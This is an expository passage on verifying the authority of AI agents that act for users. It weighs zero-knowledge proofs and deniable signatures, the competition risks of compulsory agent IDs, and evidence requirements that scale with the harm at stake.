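Cryptography can reduce the conflict. A hotel may need to know only that somebody has authorized a payment of up to $400, and an issuer can vouch for that without naming Anna. A zero-knowledge proof lets an agent show that it meets a condition without revealing the underlying information. Brown and Grubbs suggest signatures that convince the receiver but prove nothing to anybody else. For agents, though, such signatures would also weaken the evidence in a dispute over who should pay.

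Compulsory IDs could also harm competition. Flanagan notes that an agent that compares prices and never looks at advertisements threatens some companies' income. If every agent had to identify its maker, a large shop could admit its own agent and those of a few partners, but block agents that find its customers better prices. Open entry avoids this but lets in more dishonest agents.

Flanagan also points out that a company can verify an agent's authority without learning who gave it. A weather service doesn't need to know the name of an agent or its owner, but a bank moving Anna's savings needs strong evidence that she gave permission and that the agent has the right to use it. Requiring more evidence when the possible harm is greater would address much of the privacy objection, provided companies didn't collect names just for advertising.
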